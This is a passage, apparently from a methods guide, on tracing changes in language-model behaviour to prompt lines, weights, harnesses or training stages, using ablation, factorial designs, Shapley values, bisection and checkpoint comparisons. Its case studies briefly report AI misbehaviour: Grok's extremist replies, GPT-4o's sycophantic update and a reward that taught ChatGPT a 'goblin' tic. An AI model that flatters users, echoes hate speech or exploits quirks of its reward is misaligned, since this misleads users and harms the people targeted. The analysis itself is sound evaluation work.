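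A prompt change can have a small effect that still matters. One of the changes that harmed Claude Code in April 2026 was a line telling the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Anthropic had tested the line for weeks and found no decline. It discovered the harm only after removing prompt lines one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A developer who checks a prompt only on the tasks it was written for can easily miss a drop this small.

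The evaluator can find the cause in fewer rounds by removing half of the prompt, checking whether the behavior goes away, and repeatedly halving the part that contains the cause. This finds one line among 40 in about six rounds, so each round can use many more questions for the same total compute. It works only if a single line causes the behavior.

Both methods can fail when lines overlap. If two lines ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Removing all lines on the same subject together helps, as does testing a suspicious line as the only one in the prompt. The evaluator can also replace the line with a neutral sentence of similar length to check whether the instruction itself made the difference.

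Outsiders can remove lines from a system prompt to test their effect only if the prompt is visible to them. Anthropic publishes the Claude app's prompt, so they can put it into an API request and edit it there.

Developers often add an instruction to correct a particular model's habit, but the same instruction can harm another model. Anthropic wrote the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, but they also applied to Opus 4.6, and its score on the same evaluation fell by 3% as well. The company has since told its developers to restrict such instructions to the model they are meant for. The next version may also follow an old instruction more literally, so a line that once trimmed a few sentences might now remove the useful part of an answer. Or the instruction may stop working, as the request for step-by-step reasoning did with GPT-4 in June 2023.

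Running a new model with the old prompt shows what will happen to an application if its developer changes only the model. It isn't a fair measure of what the new model can do. To measure that fairly, the evaluator should spend equal effort developing a prompt for each version, using questions that are not in the final test.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI used prompt ablation to explain one of the best-known failures of a chatbot. On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X, which answers users' posts, began to produce the extremist replies behind the "MechaHitler" meme. According to the company's statement, which *groks instructies* reposts, the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot that was active for 16 hours. Outdated code made Grok susceptible to what users had already posted, including extremist views. xAI said that this was "independent of the underlying language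 model."

xAI ran several ablations and traced the behavior to three lines in Grok's instructions, according to a post from Grok's account quoted in Willison (2025). The lines told Grok to speak plainly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct," to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to write an engaging, humanlike reply. xAI concluded that in a thread that contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to produce more of it when it should have refused.

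The explanation is plausible, and instructions to match a hateful thread are an obvious possible cause. But the quoted post gives no results from the ablations, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. The short duration doesn't prove much either, because a company can also withdraw new weights within hours. xAI promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but that can't confirm what the old code sent to the model on July 8.

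Outsiders could have tested part of the claim by giving Grok the three lines and a hateful thread through the API, then removing the lines one at a time. If the replies became hateful only with the lines present, the test would show that the lines could have caused the incident, but not that they did, since the live bot had other code around it. A negative result would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

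"Independent of the underlying language model" is also too strong. A change in instructions can explain why the behavior started and stopped while the weights stayed the same. But how far a model will follow such instructions into hate speech depends on its training, and another model might have ignored them. Giving the same instructions and threads to several models would show how much of the problem was specific to Grok.

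Another Grok problem that month shows why a successful prompt fix does not prove that the prompt was the cause. Grok 4 often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although it had no official instruction to follow them, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI said that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt, shared the details on GitHub and said that a fix to the model itself would follow.

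If removing a line from the prompt stops a behavior, that line probably contributed to it. Adding a line can also stop a behavior, but the new line may only be suppressing a tendency that is still in the weights.

### Developer interface and consumer app

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, there was a dispute over whether API tests show what app users see. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, using common questions about voting and candidates. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

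In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic responded to a nonprofit's test by saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had gotten comparable results on the web interface.

Both statements can be true, because the safeguards may have been off in part of the test and still have made little difference to the answers. The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on the size of its web sample and on what it counted as comparable. With 200 questions on each interface, analyzed as independent samples, a test would reliably detect only a gap of about 13 points or more. The web version could then have had an error rate of 25% instead of 33%, and the test could have missed the difference. To resolve this, the testers would have to send the same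 questions to both interfaces on the same days, compare the answers question by question, and publish the error rate for each interface.

Testers would also have to decide what counts as the answer. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms*, Anthropic uses banners that draw on information from Democracy Works, a voting organization. A test that collects only the model's text would miss the banner, though a voter would see both. Before they start, the testers should decide whether a correct banner makes up for a wrong deadline in the text. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) likewise describes building Democracy Works' data into ChatGPT, so someone who tests only the underlying model may get different answers from those ChatGPT gives.

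Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* describes a 2024 test of election questions in which experts rated half of the AI models' answers inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces, and acknowledged that these do not always give the same answers as the chatbots. Meta objected that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not something voters would consult. That is a fair objection to a claim about what voters see, but a weaker defense of the model, since developers use it to build products for the public.

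Testing the app avoids the objection, but testers then control only the question. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study in which the format of Google's AI answers changed partway through. Around February 2, 2026, bare lists of links began to replace written summaries, more often for election questions than for others. A list of links contains no statement about a deadline that could be wrong, so the measured error rate could fall even if the model were no more accurate. Testers who save full, dated replies can at least separate the answers from before and after such a change.

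## Swapping one component at a time

Finding the line of a prompt that matters is harder when the weights changed on the same day. Suppose the refusal rates of 12% and 18% come from an app whose owner replaced the model and the system prompt together. The evaluator has copies of both prompts and can still reach both models through the API, so all four combinations can answer the same 500 requests:

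| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 12% | 15% |
| New weights | 13% | 18% |

Statisticians call a test of every combination a *factorial design*. Someone who compares only the two releases sees only the 12% and the 18%. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example of the same problem from chemistry, in which an experimenter always pairs the higher temperature with the lower dose of catalyst. The experimenter can't find out which of the two matters by repeating the same pairs, and has to test the other combinations of temperature and dose.

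### Why the split depends on the order

This example treats the four rates as exact for now. If the evaluator swaps the weights first, the refusal rate rises by 1 point, and the new prompt then adds 5. If the evaluator swaps the prompt first, the rate rises by 3 points, and the new weights then add another 3. The total is 6 points either way, but the weights account for a sixth of the rise in the first order and half in the second.

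The orders disagree because the new prompt has a larger effect on the new weights than on the old ones. Perhaps it asks for care with hazardous subjects, and the new model follows instructions more closely. The size of this *interaction* is

$$(18 - 13) - (15 - 12) = 2 \text{ points}$$

Analysts who explain why a bank's forecast changed have the same problem. They replace the old inputs with new ones in sequence, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that a different sequence can greatly change the amount they attribute to each input. One remedy is the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory that averages a component's effect over every possible order. The weights get (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points and the prompt (5 + 3)/2 = 4. For a set $N$ of $n$ changed components, the general formula is

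$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where $v(S)$ is the refusal rate when the components in $S$ are new and the rest are old. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before component $i$.

Shapley values always add up to the total change. As *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains, they also give equal shares to components that contribute equally in every combination, and nothing to a component that never makes a difference. These are good rules for dividing a total fairly, but there is no true split for them to reveal. The 2 points of interaction appear only when the new prompt is used with the new weights, so more data could not show that either one produced them alone. *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease* makes this point about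 genes and environment by comparing them to the sides of a rectangle, whose area can't be attributed mainly to its length or its width.

It is easier to choose a figure once the decision is clear:

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if a developer adopts the new model but keeps the old prompt? | 13% − 12% | 1 point more |
| What happens if a developer keeps the old model but adopts the new prompt? | 15% − 12% | 3 points more |
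| How much would it help to restore the old prompt now? | 18% − 13% | 5 points less |
| How much would it help to restore the old model now? | 18% − 15% | 3 points less |
| How can a report divide the whole rise into shares that add up? | Average over both orders | Weights 2, prompt 4 |

Restoring only the old prompt would lower the rate by 5 points, and restoring only the old model would lower it by 3. These add up to 8 points, more than the 6-point rise, because undoing either change also removes the interaction between them, so the sum counts it twice. By the definition used for the journalist's headline, the new weights raised the rate by 3 points, but safety training is only one of the things that may have changed in them.

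Whether an interaction exists can also depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If a prompt raises one model's refusal rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 15% to 30%, it adds 10 percentage points to the first rate and 15 to the second, but doubles both. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, cautions that neither differences nor ratios point to a particular biological mechanism. The running example has an interaction on both scales, because the prompt multiplies the refusal rate by 1.25 with the old weights and by 1.38 with the new ones.

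Interactions between models and harnesses seem to be common. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a test of three models in three harnesses on coding tasks. In six of the nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses, changing the harness reversed which model scored higher. Some of these reversals are probably noise. The gap between the highest and lowest model scores in each harness was only 2.5 to 5 points, about as much as one agent's score can vary between runs, and Liu and Han point out that studies which swap whole harnesses have run each combination only once or twice. They also cite a stronger result by Starace (2026), who found a significant interaction between harness and model on the GAIA benchmark in a preregistered analysis.

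Studies like these often report the share of the variation in scores that comes from the harness, and this figure is easy to misread. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation among the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs, then counts the interaction toward the harness's share. If we apply this rule to the four refusal rates, with the prompt in place of the harness, the prompt accounts for 81% of the variation, although its Shapley value is only two-thirds of the rise. Measures of variation square each effect, which magnifies the larger one. It would also be just as reasonable to count the interaction toward the model. The share also depends on what the researchers chose to test. If they test three similar models in three very different harnesses, the harness will look decisive. According to *Diversity and its causes*, the biologist Richard Lewontin objected to reading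 causes into heritability figures for the same reason, because those figures depend on which genotypes and environments are in the sample.

### How much data an interaction needs

The four rates are not really exact, and an interaction is harder to measure than the effect of one component. Suppose the evaluator divides $N$ replies equally among the four combinations, and each reply has a variance of $\sigma^2$. A component's average effect, or *main effect*, compares half of the replies with the other half. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on only half of the replies. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the standard errors:

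$$SE_{\text{main}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default, detecting it takes sixteen times as much data.

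If each combination replies once to each of the 500 requests, the noise in the null test implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for the main effects and 2.3 for the interaction. The prompt's average effect of 4 points is clearly significant. The weights' average effect of 2 points is not quite significant, and the interaction could be anywhere from −2.6 to 6.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction would require about 11 replies per request from each combination, or 22,000 replies in total, and the result would still apply only to these 500 requests.

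A test that has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When the test does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, so it is best to report the interaction with its interval.

### Five changed components

Suppose a release changed the weights, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the reasoning effort and the rule for shortening long transcripts. Testing all $2^5 = 32$ combinations of old and new components with 500 requests each would require 16,000 replies.

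A *half fraction* tests only 16 of the 32 combinations. *The 2k Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) describes the method. It codes each component +1 if it is new and −1 if it is old, and keeps only the combinations whose five codes multiply to +1, which are those with one, three or five new components. Each component is new in eight runs and old in the other eight. The 16 refusal rates are just enough to estimate the overall average, the five main effects and the ten interactions between pairs.

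With only 16 runs, the evaluator can't estimate every interaction separately. In these runs, the product of the codes for weights and prompt always equals the product of the codes for tools, effort and transcript rule. The estimated interaction between weights and prompt therefore includes any three-way interaction among the other components, and the data can't separate the two. The evaluator has to assume that interactions among three or more components are small. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, says that being unable to estimate them "is usually not a serious loss."

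This half fraction also leaves out the combination in which every component is old. The evaluator will normally have measured that combination already and can add it as a seventeenth run, as long as the test has not changed since.

Testing a smaller fraction of the possible combinations makes more effects impossible to tell apart. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment on an agent that sets up scientific simulations, using eight of the 16 combinations of four components. The eight runs separate the main effects from the interactions between pairs of components, but they can't separate those interactions from one another. The researchers also ran the combination predicted to be best from the main effects, because it wasn't among the eight.

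An evaluator can also start from the old release and swap one component at a time. This takes only six runs, but it can't reveal interactions and it uses the data less efficiently. With 8,000 replies and the noise of the null test, the standard error of each component's effect is about 1 point with single swaps and about 0.6 with the half fraction. Single swaps would need 24,000 replies to match the half fraction's precision, because most of their runs contain information about only one component. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends factorial trials of therapies for the same reason. However, a main effect from a factorial design averages over many combinations that nobody would ship.

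A reasonable compromise is to test each component twice, once by putting its new version into the old release and once by putting its old version back into the new release. This takes 12 runs, including the two unmodified releases. In the two-component example, the weights account for 1 point in the first test and 3 points in the second. A large gap between a component's two figures suggests that it interacts with another component.

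*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows how single swaps can mislead. Liu ran all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining several facts, a small Llama model with tool use alone scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding only structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding only reflection lowered it to 0.212. If these losses added up, adding both would have given a score of 0.145, but the actual score was 0.271.

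Much of this apparently large three-way interaction was probably luck. When Liu repeated the test with ten random seeds, including the original one, the score beat the simple prediction by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.126 in the first run. Experimenters who use a half fraction assume that three-way interactions like this are negligible.

Liu also calculated Shapley values, which were 0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning. The values for all five components added up to the difference in score between the full agent and the bare model. But the tool-use text also contained the command for submitting an answer, so an agent without it could hardly score at all. The 0.177 therefore reflects both the tools and the ability to submit an answer. New weights also combine several changes, and a Shapley value can't separate the effects of changes that the evaluator swapped together.

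Testing combinations helps only if the tests measure the behavior that changed. OpenAI tested the adjustments in its sycophantic GPT-4o update separately and together, and tried the combined model on a small share of users. The combined model's results looked good because none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, so all 32 combinations would have looked good on the same tests.

### Searching through intermediate versions

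When changes arrived one after another, the evaluator can search the history for the one that caused the new behavior. Programmers do this with *bisection*, which repeatedly halves the range of versions between the last good one and the first bad one, the same way repeated halving can find a line in a prompt. *BISCEPTER* (2026) explains that bisection requires only an ordered history and a test that distinguishes good versions from bad ones. Searching sixteen changes takes four tests. The paper proposes dividing the history by the estimated probability that each change caused the problem. This makes sense for models too, since a major release is more likely to be the cause than a minor one.

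Outsiders can bisect dated snapshots, published system prompts and any old harness releases they can still install, but only the provider can bisect the versions saved during training.

Bisection has trouble with tests that give inconsistent results. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) notes that programmers normally blame a new failure on the latest change, but a flaky test can fail without any change. A refusal rate is always somewhat flaky. Suppose a single step raised it from 12% to 18%, and the evaluator counts any version above 15% as having the new behavior. With one reply to each of the same 500 requests, each test will be wrong about once in 200 times. If the step raised the rate by only 3 points and the cutoff is still halfway, each test will be wrong about one time in ten, and a search of four tests will end at the right step about two times in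 three. Collecting four replies per request brings each test's error rate back down to about one in 200.

If many changes arrived at once, there is no sequence to search. For this case, Zeller's *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999) presents *delta debugging*, which tests subsets of the changes until it finds a minimal set that causes the failure. Delta debugging traced a failure in a programming tool to one change among 178,000 changed lines within a few hours. Because it looks for a set, it can also find changes that cause a problem only in combination.

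### When one combination is missing

Some combinations become impossible to run once a model retires, because requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. As of December 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027, and Opus 4.6 no earlier than February 5. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. The best time to run the mixed combinations is therefore during the notice period, with every reply saved. After that, a cloud company may still offer the model, since Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own schedules.

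New versions can also remove settings. Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, so an evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 at temperature zero can't repeat that test on Opus 5.5. To compare the two models, the evaluator would have to retest Opus 4.6 at the default temperature.

Suppose the old model was retired before anyone tried the new prompt on it. The evaluator has the saved 12% and can still measure the 13% and the 18%, but not the 15%. The three known rates attribute 1 point to the weights and 5 to the prompt, but only with the weights swapped first. Without the missing rate, the evaluator can't calculate the interaction. If the evaluator assumes that the interaction is no larger than 3 points in either direction, the weights' effect under the new prompt lies between −2 and 4 points, and their Shapley value between −0.5 and 2.5. An honest report would give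 that range and the assumption behind it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could still run the missing combination itself.

### Where two models' reviews diverged

Guo's study of AI peer reviewers used swaps to find where in a model's work a change arose. The share of papers rated acceptable fell from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. Google's models showed a similar drop on 60 submissions, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In both comparisons, no paper moved from reject to accept.

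Reruns on a smaller set of 24 papers changed five verdicts for Flash and three for Hydrogen, in both directions, compared with one for each Opus version.

Guo then checked whether the instructions or the software had produced the gap. The standard prompt told the models that most submissions are not accepted and that they should neither inflate nor deflate their scores. Guo removed that sentence, replaced it with a stated acceptance rate of about 30%, and, in a separate test, replaced the long system prompt of Claude Code, the program that ran the reviews, with a single line:

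| Setup | Acceptable to Opus 4.6 | Acceptable to Opus 5.5 | Gap on shared papers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| Without the sentence on scoring | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| With a stated 30% acceptance rate | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| With a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

A gap of at least 43 points remained in every setup, so none of these changes fully explains it. But the last row shows that the gap's size depends on the client. Replacing Claude Code's prompt lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The 25-point figure is imprecise because there were only about two dozen papers, but far more papers' ratings changed than in a rerun.

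The exchange of critiques with their scores removed, in which each version also rated its own, separates writing a critique from scoring it. In one round the scorer saw only the critique, and in another it also saw the paper. These are the shares rated acceptable for the 22 papers in both rounds:

| Author of the critique | Scorer sees the paper | Opus 4.6 as scorer | Opus 5.5 as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
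| Opus 4.6 | No | 36% | 64% |
| Opus 5.5 | No | 0% | 7% |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | 64% | 36% |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 14% | 14% |

In their original reviews of these papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. Guo splits this 68-point fall into three terms. The *critique term* is the effect of replacing the old critique with the new one, averaged over both scorers. The *scorer term* is the effect of replacing the scorer, averaged over both critiques. These two averages are the Shapley values for the two swaps. The *verdict term* is the remainder. Opus 4.6's acceptance rate was 46 points higher in its original reviews than when it rated its own stripped critiques without the paper. For Opus 5.5 the gap was only 7 points, so the verdict term is 7 − 46 = −39.

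| Term, in points | Scorer sees only the critique | Scorer also sees the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | −47 | −36 |
| Scorer | +17 | −14 |
| Verdict | −39 | −18 |

The critique term is large in both columns, so a substantial part of the change comes from what Opus 5.5 writes about a paper. On a larger set of 79 papers, where the scoring model couldn't see the paper, the critique term was −35 points, and it was the same when GPT-6.1 Sol did all the scoring. Harsher wording explains some of this, since the term shrank to −24 points after another model rewrote every critique in neutral language. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. If that check is reliable, most of the additional weaknesses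 Opus 5.5 found are real. That doesn't make its verdicts right, since the human reviewers rated the papers in the smaller set acceptable 31% of the time, which is between the two versions' rates.

The scorer term changed sign when the scorer could see the paper as well as the critique. Opus 5.5 was the more lenient scorer with the critique alone and the harsher one with both, so whether the new version scores more harshly depends on whether it also sees the paper. The verdict term fell by more than half when the paper was visible, which suggests that much of it came from information in the papers that the critiques had left out.

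Whether the paper was visible mattered even more for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose acceptance rates differed by 25 points. The critique term was only −4 points without the paper and −21 with it. For the two Gemini models, the critique term was −51 of −71 points without the paper, but Guo did not repeat that test with the paper visible.

Guo also tested the versions between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and the results show how bisection can go wrong:

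| Opus version | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers rated acceptable | 82% | 46% | 54% | 17% | 12% |

Halfway between the first and last rates is 47%. Someone using bisection would test Opus 4.8 first, find its rate above 47%, then test Opus 5 and attribute the change to the step between them. They would never test Opus 4.7, so they would miss an equally large fall at the first step. With only three versions between the first and last, it is better to test them all. The content of the reviews also changed at the first step. Of the reviews Opus 4.6 wrote, 18% questioned the paper's novelty, compared with 46% to 83% for each later Claude model.

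These experiments show that much of the change occurs when the model writes critiques, and roughly when that change appeared, but they can't identify the training that caused it. The new version could list more weaknesses because it was trained to flatter less, to check technical arguments more carefully, or simply to be more thorough. Swapping critiques between finished models can't separate these possibilities, because every critique the new version writes reflects all the changes made in training.

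## Tracing a change to safety training or another training stage

Separating the effects of different training changes requires testing unreleased versions of the model. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training and usually at the end of each stage, so they can test the model just before and just after safety training. They can also repeat the training without the safety stage, or with the previous version's safety data in place of the new data. Retraining is far more expensive, but unlike testing saved checkpoints, it can show how the final model would have behaved with different safety training.

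### Checkpoints before and after a stage

Suppose the developer of versions A and B gives the 500 requests to three checkpoints of each, with the same system prompt, serving stack and grader:

| Checkpoint | Version A refuses | Version B refuses | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| After safety training | 15% | 16% | 1 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics | 12% | 18% | 6 |

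Safety training raised the refusal rate by 11 points in both versions. It is the main reason either model refuses anything, but it doesn't add to the 6-point gap between them because its immediate effect is the same in both. Five of those 6 points appear in the final stage, which lowered A's rate by 3 points and raised B's by 2. On this evidence, the journalist would be right that safety training makes the model cautious, but wrong that the *new* safety training made it more cautious than before.

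But the checkpoints only show when the gap appeared. B's new safety data might have taught it to look for hidden motives, a habit that made little difference until the final stage rewarded longer reasoning. To find out, the developer has to go back to B's checkpoint from before safety training, train it on A's safety data, repeat the later stages unchanged and test the finished model. The result is B's refusal rate with the old safety training, which is the number missing from the journalist's story. If it is 13%, the new safety data accounts for 5 of the 6 points, even though those points only appeared in the final stage.

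Retraining adds noise because it involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. If their refusal rates typically vary by 1.5 points, this noise alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. With the 1.65 points from the paired test, the combined standard error is 2.7 points, and the smallest reliably detectable change becomes 7.5 points. Only more training runs, not more requests, can reduce the training noise, and each run is expensive for a large model.

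The earliest checkpoints can also be hard to score. After only its initial training, a model continues text instead of answering it, so it may follow a question about household cleaners with more questions on the same topic. Refusal rates mean little until the model reliably responds to requests.

### Other causes that resemble safety training

Each training stage changes weights set by earlier stages, so a later stage can weaken safety training even if it is unrelated to safety. Training on correct medical advice did this in Kaplan's models. B might therefore refuse more than A only because its final stage was shorter and undid less of the safety training.

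A training stage can also change behavior through features of its data other than the topic, such as its length. Kempf and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a copy they had trained on risky financial advice. The copy's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, but the grader saw a difference in harmful advice on only 3.4% of the prompts. An evaluator who found the copy less helpful could correctly trace the change to the training, but could easily attribute it to the bad advice when the short replies were responsible. A placebo copy, trained on sound advice of the same length, would separate the two effects.

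Training data often carries over from one version to the next. If A wrote some of B's example responses, B can learn A's caution from them even without its own safety stage. Training B without that stage would then understate how much of B's caution originally came from safety training. To correct for this, the developer needs a record of which model wrote each example.

Safety scores can also rise because the model has become more capable. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it recognizes as harmful and 10% of those it doesn't. If it gets better at seeing through disguised requests and recognizes 90% of harmful requests instead of 70%, its score rises from 69.5% to 86.5% with no change in safety training. The same gain in understanding could lower its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound alarming. One check is to ask both versions separately what each request is for,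 then compare their refusals only on requests that both understood. This check is only partial, because safety training can also teach a model to recognize harmful requests.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them is an unusually good way to tell a safeguard's refusals from those that come from safety training. An organization with access to both can send them identical requests through the API. If Fable blocks requests that Mythos answers, and does so more often than noise would explain, the different safeguards are almost certainly the cause.

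When both models decline a request, the cause is less clear. In the first such pair, Anthropic lifted the safeguards on the restricted model, Mythos 5, only "in some areas," so the refusals could come from a shared safeguard instead of the training. Fable 5's answers also need checking, because the fallback model may have written them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists the affected subjects as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's output). A tester who missed this might conclude from the weaker fallback model's answers that training had made Fable worse at those subjects.

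Anthropic released three of these pairs in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the second restricted model, Mythos 5.1, went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. A partner who tested two successive pairs could use Mythos as a control:

$$\text{part due to Fable's own safeguards} = \left[R(F_{\text{new}}) - R(F_{\text{old}})\right] - \left[R(M_{\text{new}}) - R(M_{\text{old}})\right]$$

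Here $R$ is the refusal rate, $F$ is Fable and $M$ is Mythos. If Fable's rate rose from 9% to 14% and Mythos's from 6% to 7%, then 4 points of Fable's 5-point rise would depend on safeguards that Mythos lacks. The safeguards' rules might still be the same. If a filter reads the model's replies and the new weights produce more detailed ones, an unchanged filter will block more of them. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to run the old filter on the new model's replies.

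### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has reported comparing a model with a version trained without the change in question. As Moonshot scaled up post-training for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the data for *mid-training*, a stage between the initial training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both because it planned to publish the weights, but it kept the ordinary coding tasks.

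The company then measured the effect on an internal test built from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
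|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous release | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, trained without it | 81.0% |

K3 is the wrong control for measuring the effect of the data removal because, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Hacking ability rose by 47.7 points between the two releases, so someone who knew about the removal but compared only those two might conclude that it had failed or even backfired. Comparing both with the unreleased version shows that the other changes added 57.2 points and removing the data took away 9.5.

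Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, reports that Moonshot built both versions to the same scheme, so this is a matched control, at least for the removal as a whole. Because the material was missing from both stages, the comparison can't show which stage mattered more. It also lacks a placebo, such as a third version with the same amount of unrelated code removed, so part of the loss could come from less programming practice in general.

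The 9.5-point difference is also less certain than it looks. All three scores fit a test of 21 tasks (7, 19 and 17 solved), as does the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a DeepSeek model. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. Even if the released model failed only two tasks that the other version solved, and solved none that the other version failed, the exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5. At least six such losses are needed for significance at the 5% level, which would take 63 tasks at this rate. The gain over K3 is significant even with 21. It is still plausible that removing the data weakened the skill, since a model with less practice at a task is usually worse at it, but the size of the effect is poorly known. Outsiders can test the released weights but can't repeat the comparison without the other version.

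### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much odder habit to a training stage, this time without retraining a model. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

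The first clue was where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and the one called Nerdy added a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

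OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is a fair argument against a trend, but the concentration could have other causes. As OpenAI acknowledged, the prompt alone could have encouraged such language. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then examined the rewards. With help from Codex, staff compared replies from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since the compared replies answered the same task, differences between users' questions can't explain the higher scores.

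The audit does not show that the words themselves earned the higher scores. A reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing each goblin with a plainer word and scoring the reply again would be an easy way to find out whether the word itself mattered. OpenAI also noticed this signal because it stood out from the others, so the result could be partly due to chance. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them. A signal equally likely to favor either kind of reply would favor the creature replies in at least 16 datasets about 1.3% of the time, but with 20 such signals, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one would do so. Coincidence still seems unlikely, because the earlier clue had already pointed to the Nerdy personality.

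A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. These were harder to explain, because the reward had applied only when that prompt was present during training. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures with and without the prompt as training went on, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

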